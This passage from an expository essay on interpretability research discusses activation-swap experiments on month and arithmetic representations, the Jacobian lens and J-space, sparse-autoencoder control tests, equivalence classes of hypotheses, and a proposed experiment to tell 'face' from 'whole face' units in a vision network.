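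The reverse swap also worked. Copying the activation from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and the model converted sums into months about as accurately as it answered ordinary month questions. The researchers had located the relevant directions separately for addition and for months, so their training method did not guarantee that swaps between the tasks would work.

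These results refine the earlier interpretation of the circles but don't contradict the swaps. Engels and colleagues edited the token that names the starting day or month, where a circle is present. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines the starting month with the interval. There, they could not reliably find a circle until several layers after the answer had started to appear. The circle can therefore carry the starting month even if the model does not calculate by rotating around it. In Shi and colleagues' terms, swapping the circle supports a claim at level 5, but the claim that the model rotates around it would fail at level 6.

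Feucht and colleagues also found 28 units that do much of the addition for months, days, hours and ordinary numbers. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other units in that part of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. A researcher who tested these units only on calendar questions might well have labelled them as representing months. The swaps show that this label would be too narrow.

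### Words the model is ready to say

Interventions can also distinguish the part of a vector that affects behaviour from the part that only accompanies it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it is available to many parts of the brain.

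Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change to an activation in one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

Here *h* is an activation, ℓ is the layer, *t* is the edited token and *t*′ is the token where the effect appears. Combining this average with the model's rule for choosing words gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Activations made from a few of these directions form what Gurnee and colleagues call the *J-space*.

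Swapping two words means exchanging the activation's readings along their two directions and leaving the part perpendicular to both unchanged. For example, if the directions for "France" and "Japan" are perpendicular and have readings of 4 and 1, the swap changes the readings to 1 and 4. If the model was about to name the country's capital, it should now answer "Tokyo" instead of "Paris".

Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space part of a concept's vector made up only 6 to 7% of its variance, but swapping that part redirected the model's answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on only 5%. If variance here means squared length, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. A component's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and a label based on the whole vector might mostly describe what has little effect on the answer.

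The lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model writes, so it is not surprising that swapping them changes the output. The result is more informative when the model has to work out the new answer from the swapped concept, as in the capitals example, than when it repeats the swapped word. The division between the two parts also depends on how many lens directions the researchers allow, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

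The vocabulary limits which category boundaries the method can find. The method has a direction for "face" if the word is a single token, but the basic version has none for "whole face". A swap could show that the model uses a representation it tends to express as "face", without showing whether that representation includes faces with a covered mouth.

The evidence also comes mainly from Anthropic, which published the report about its own models. The company invited outside experts to comment, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on exchanges with a member of the team while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on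 an open model. No one appears to have independently replicated the swap results yet.

### How many latents does an edit need?

An edit that changes many latents at once is weak evidence that any one of them has the right category, because even a random dictionary with enough directions can produce almost any change in an activation. This is a problem for evaluating sparse autoencoders, since dictionaries with frozen random directions sometimes did nearly as well as trained ones on the editing test RAVEL.

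Makelov and colleagues proposed a stricter test of *sparse control* in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They used sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to predict who received something, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They changed one attribute, such as a name, by changing only a few latents, and checked whether the model then behaved as it would with the activation from a sentence that had the other name. The test distinguished trained dictionaries from one whose decoder directions were frozen at random values.

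The limit on latents matters because an edit made with random directions would need many of them. The best random direction in a large dictionary has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the change a researcher wants to make, so it can account for about 2% (0.14²) of that change's squared length. A trained latent that points in the right direction could make most of the change alone.

The test suits realism, because a dictionary does well only if its directions fit changes that affect the model's behavior. But the researchers chose the attributes. A dictionary with one latent for each name could pass, and so could one with a latent for each pairing of a name with its position in the sentence, as long as the limit allowed enough changes. Passing shows that a dictionary can control the chosen attributes efficiently, and several dictionaries may be able to do that.

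### Ties and unnatural states

If two categories predict the same effect for every edit on every tested input, successful edits do not favour either one. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish an *equivalence class*. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, but looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up does not. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers cannot tell whether a unit represents sentiment or topic until they find or create cases where only one of them changes.

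They also use refusal as an example. If a model starts refusing requests after researchers edit a layer, the researchers can conclude that editing this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt. The layer might carry "this request is harmful", "this request mentions a weapon" or "begin with an apology", any of which could produce the same refusals on a narrow set of prompts.

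An edit may also put the network in a state it never enters on its own. The imaginary face unit has an activation of 3 on a photograph without a face, so setting it to zero doesn't simulate the absence of a face. Setting it to 3 would be a better test.

Swapping natural readings can create unnatural states too. Suppose one unit is 1 for whole faces and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A second unit is 0 on every photograph, but later layers would react to it if it became active. The activation is (1, 0) for a whole face and (0, 0) for a partial face. Swapping the reading along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) from the whole face into the partial one raises that reading from 0 to 0.71 and changes the activation to (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now active, so the output changes.

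One unit supplies the diagonal's correlation with whole faces and the other supplies the effect, and the network never combines them without the edit, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses the diagonal to represent whole faces. Researchers can look for this mistake by editing each unit separately. They can also check whether the edited activation resembles any that real inputs produce, though deciding how close it has to be means drawing another boundary.

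### A test for "face" and "whole face"

The swaps between months and sums suggest how to design an experiment on a vision network. Suppose the network has two outputs, one that estimates whether a face is present and another whether an expression is readable. The unit is again the imaginary face unit, with an activation of 40 for whole faces, 15 for partial faces and 3 for other things.

The inputs are 1,000 photographs in three versions. One version shows a whole face, one has a scarf covering the mouth, and one has background in place of the person. The edit copies the unit's activation from one version of a photograph into the network's run on another version and leaves the other units in that layer unchanged. The table shows what each label predicts if the network uses the unit for both outputs.

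| Photograph | Edit to the unit | If the content is "face" | If the content is "whole face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face | 3 → 40 | Face output rises | Both outputs rise |
| No face | 3 → 15 | Face output rises | No change |
| Covered mouth | 15 → 3 | Face output falls | No change |
| Covered mouth | 15 → 40 | No change | Expression output rises |
| Whole face | 40 → 15 | No change | Expression output falls |

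The first edit is the most obvious one to try, but it can't show which label is right if a researcher measures only the face output, because both labels predict an increase. The other four edits distinguish between the labels. As a control, the researchers should also copy the activation from one whole face to another, which should have little effect on either output.

The results might fit neither column. If the face output followed the "face" column and the expression output followed the "whole face" column, the unit would be like the cell with two readers and two contents, with one cutoff between 3 and 15 and another between 15 and 40. The researchers could locate the cutoffs by raising the activation from 3 to 40 in small steps. If both outputs rose smoothly throughout, there would be no boundary, and "amount of visible face" would be a better description than either category.

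Setting the unit's activation to 40 for a photograph with a covered mouth conflicts with other units, which still respond to the scarf. The researchers can check the result using photographs without changing any activations. In the earlier example, a whole face in shadow produced 20 and a brightly lit face with a covered mouth produced 30. If the expression output depends on a cutoff of about 25, it should tend to be too low for the first photograph and too high for the second. Finding those errors would support the "whole face" column without putting the network in an unnatural state.

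Even a clear result would leave "whole face" tied with "visible mouth", because all the partial faces in this experiment have a covered mouth. To separate the two, the researchers need photographs in which sunglasses cover the eyes but the mouth is visible. The unit's activation for these should be near 15 if "whole face" is right and near 40 if "visible mouth" is right. If it is near 40, the researchers can copy that activation into the network while it processes the scarf photographs and see whether the expression output still rises. Testing upside-down faces would require another set of photographs, and if the unit responded weakly to them, theories of function would still differ on whether that response was an error.
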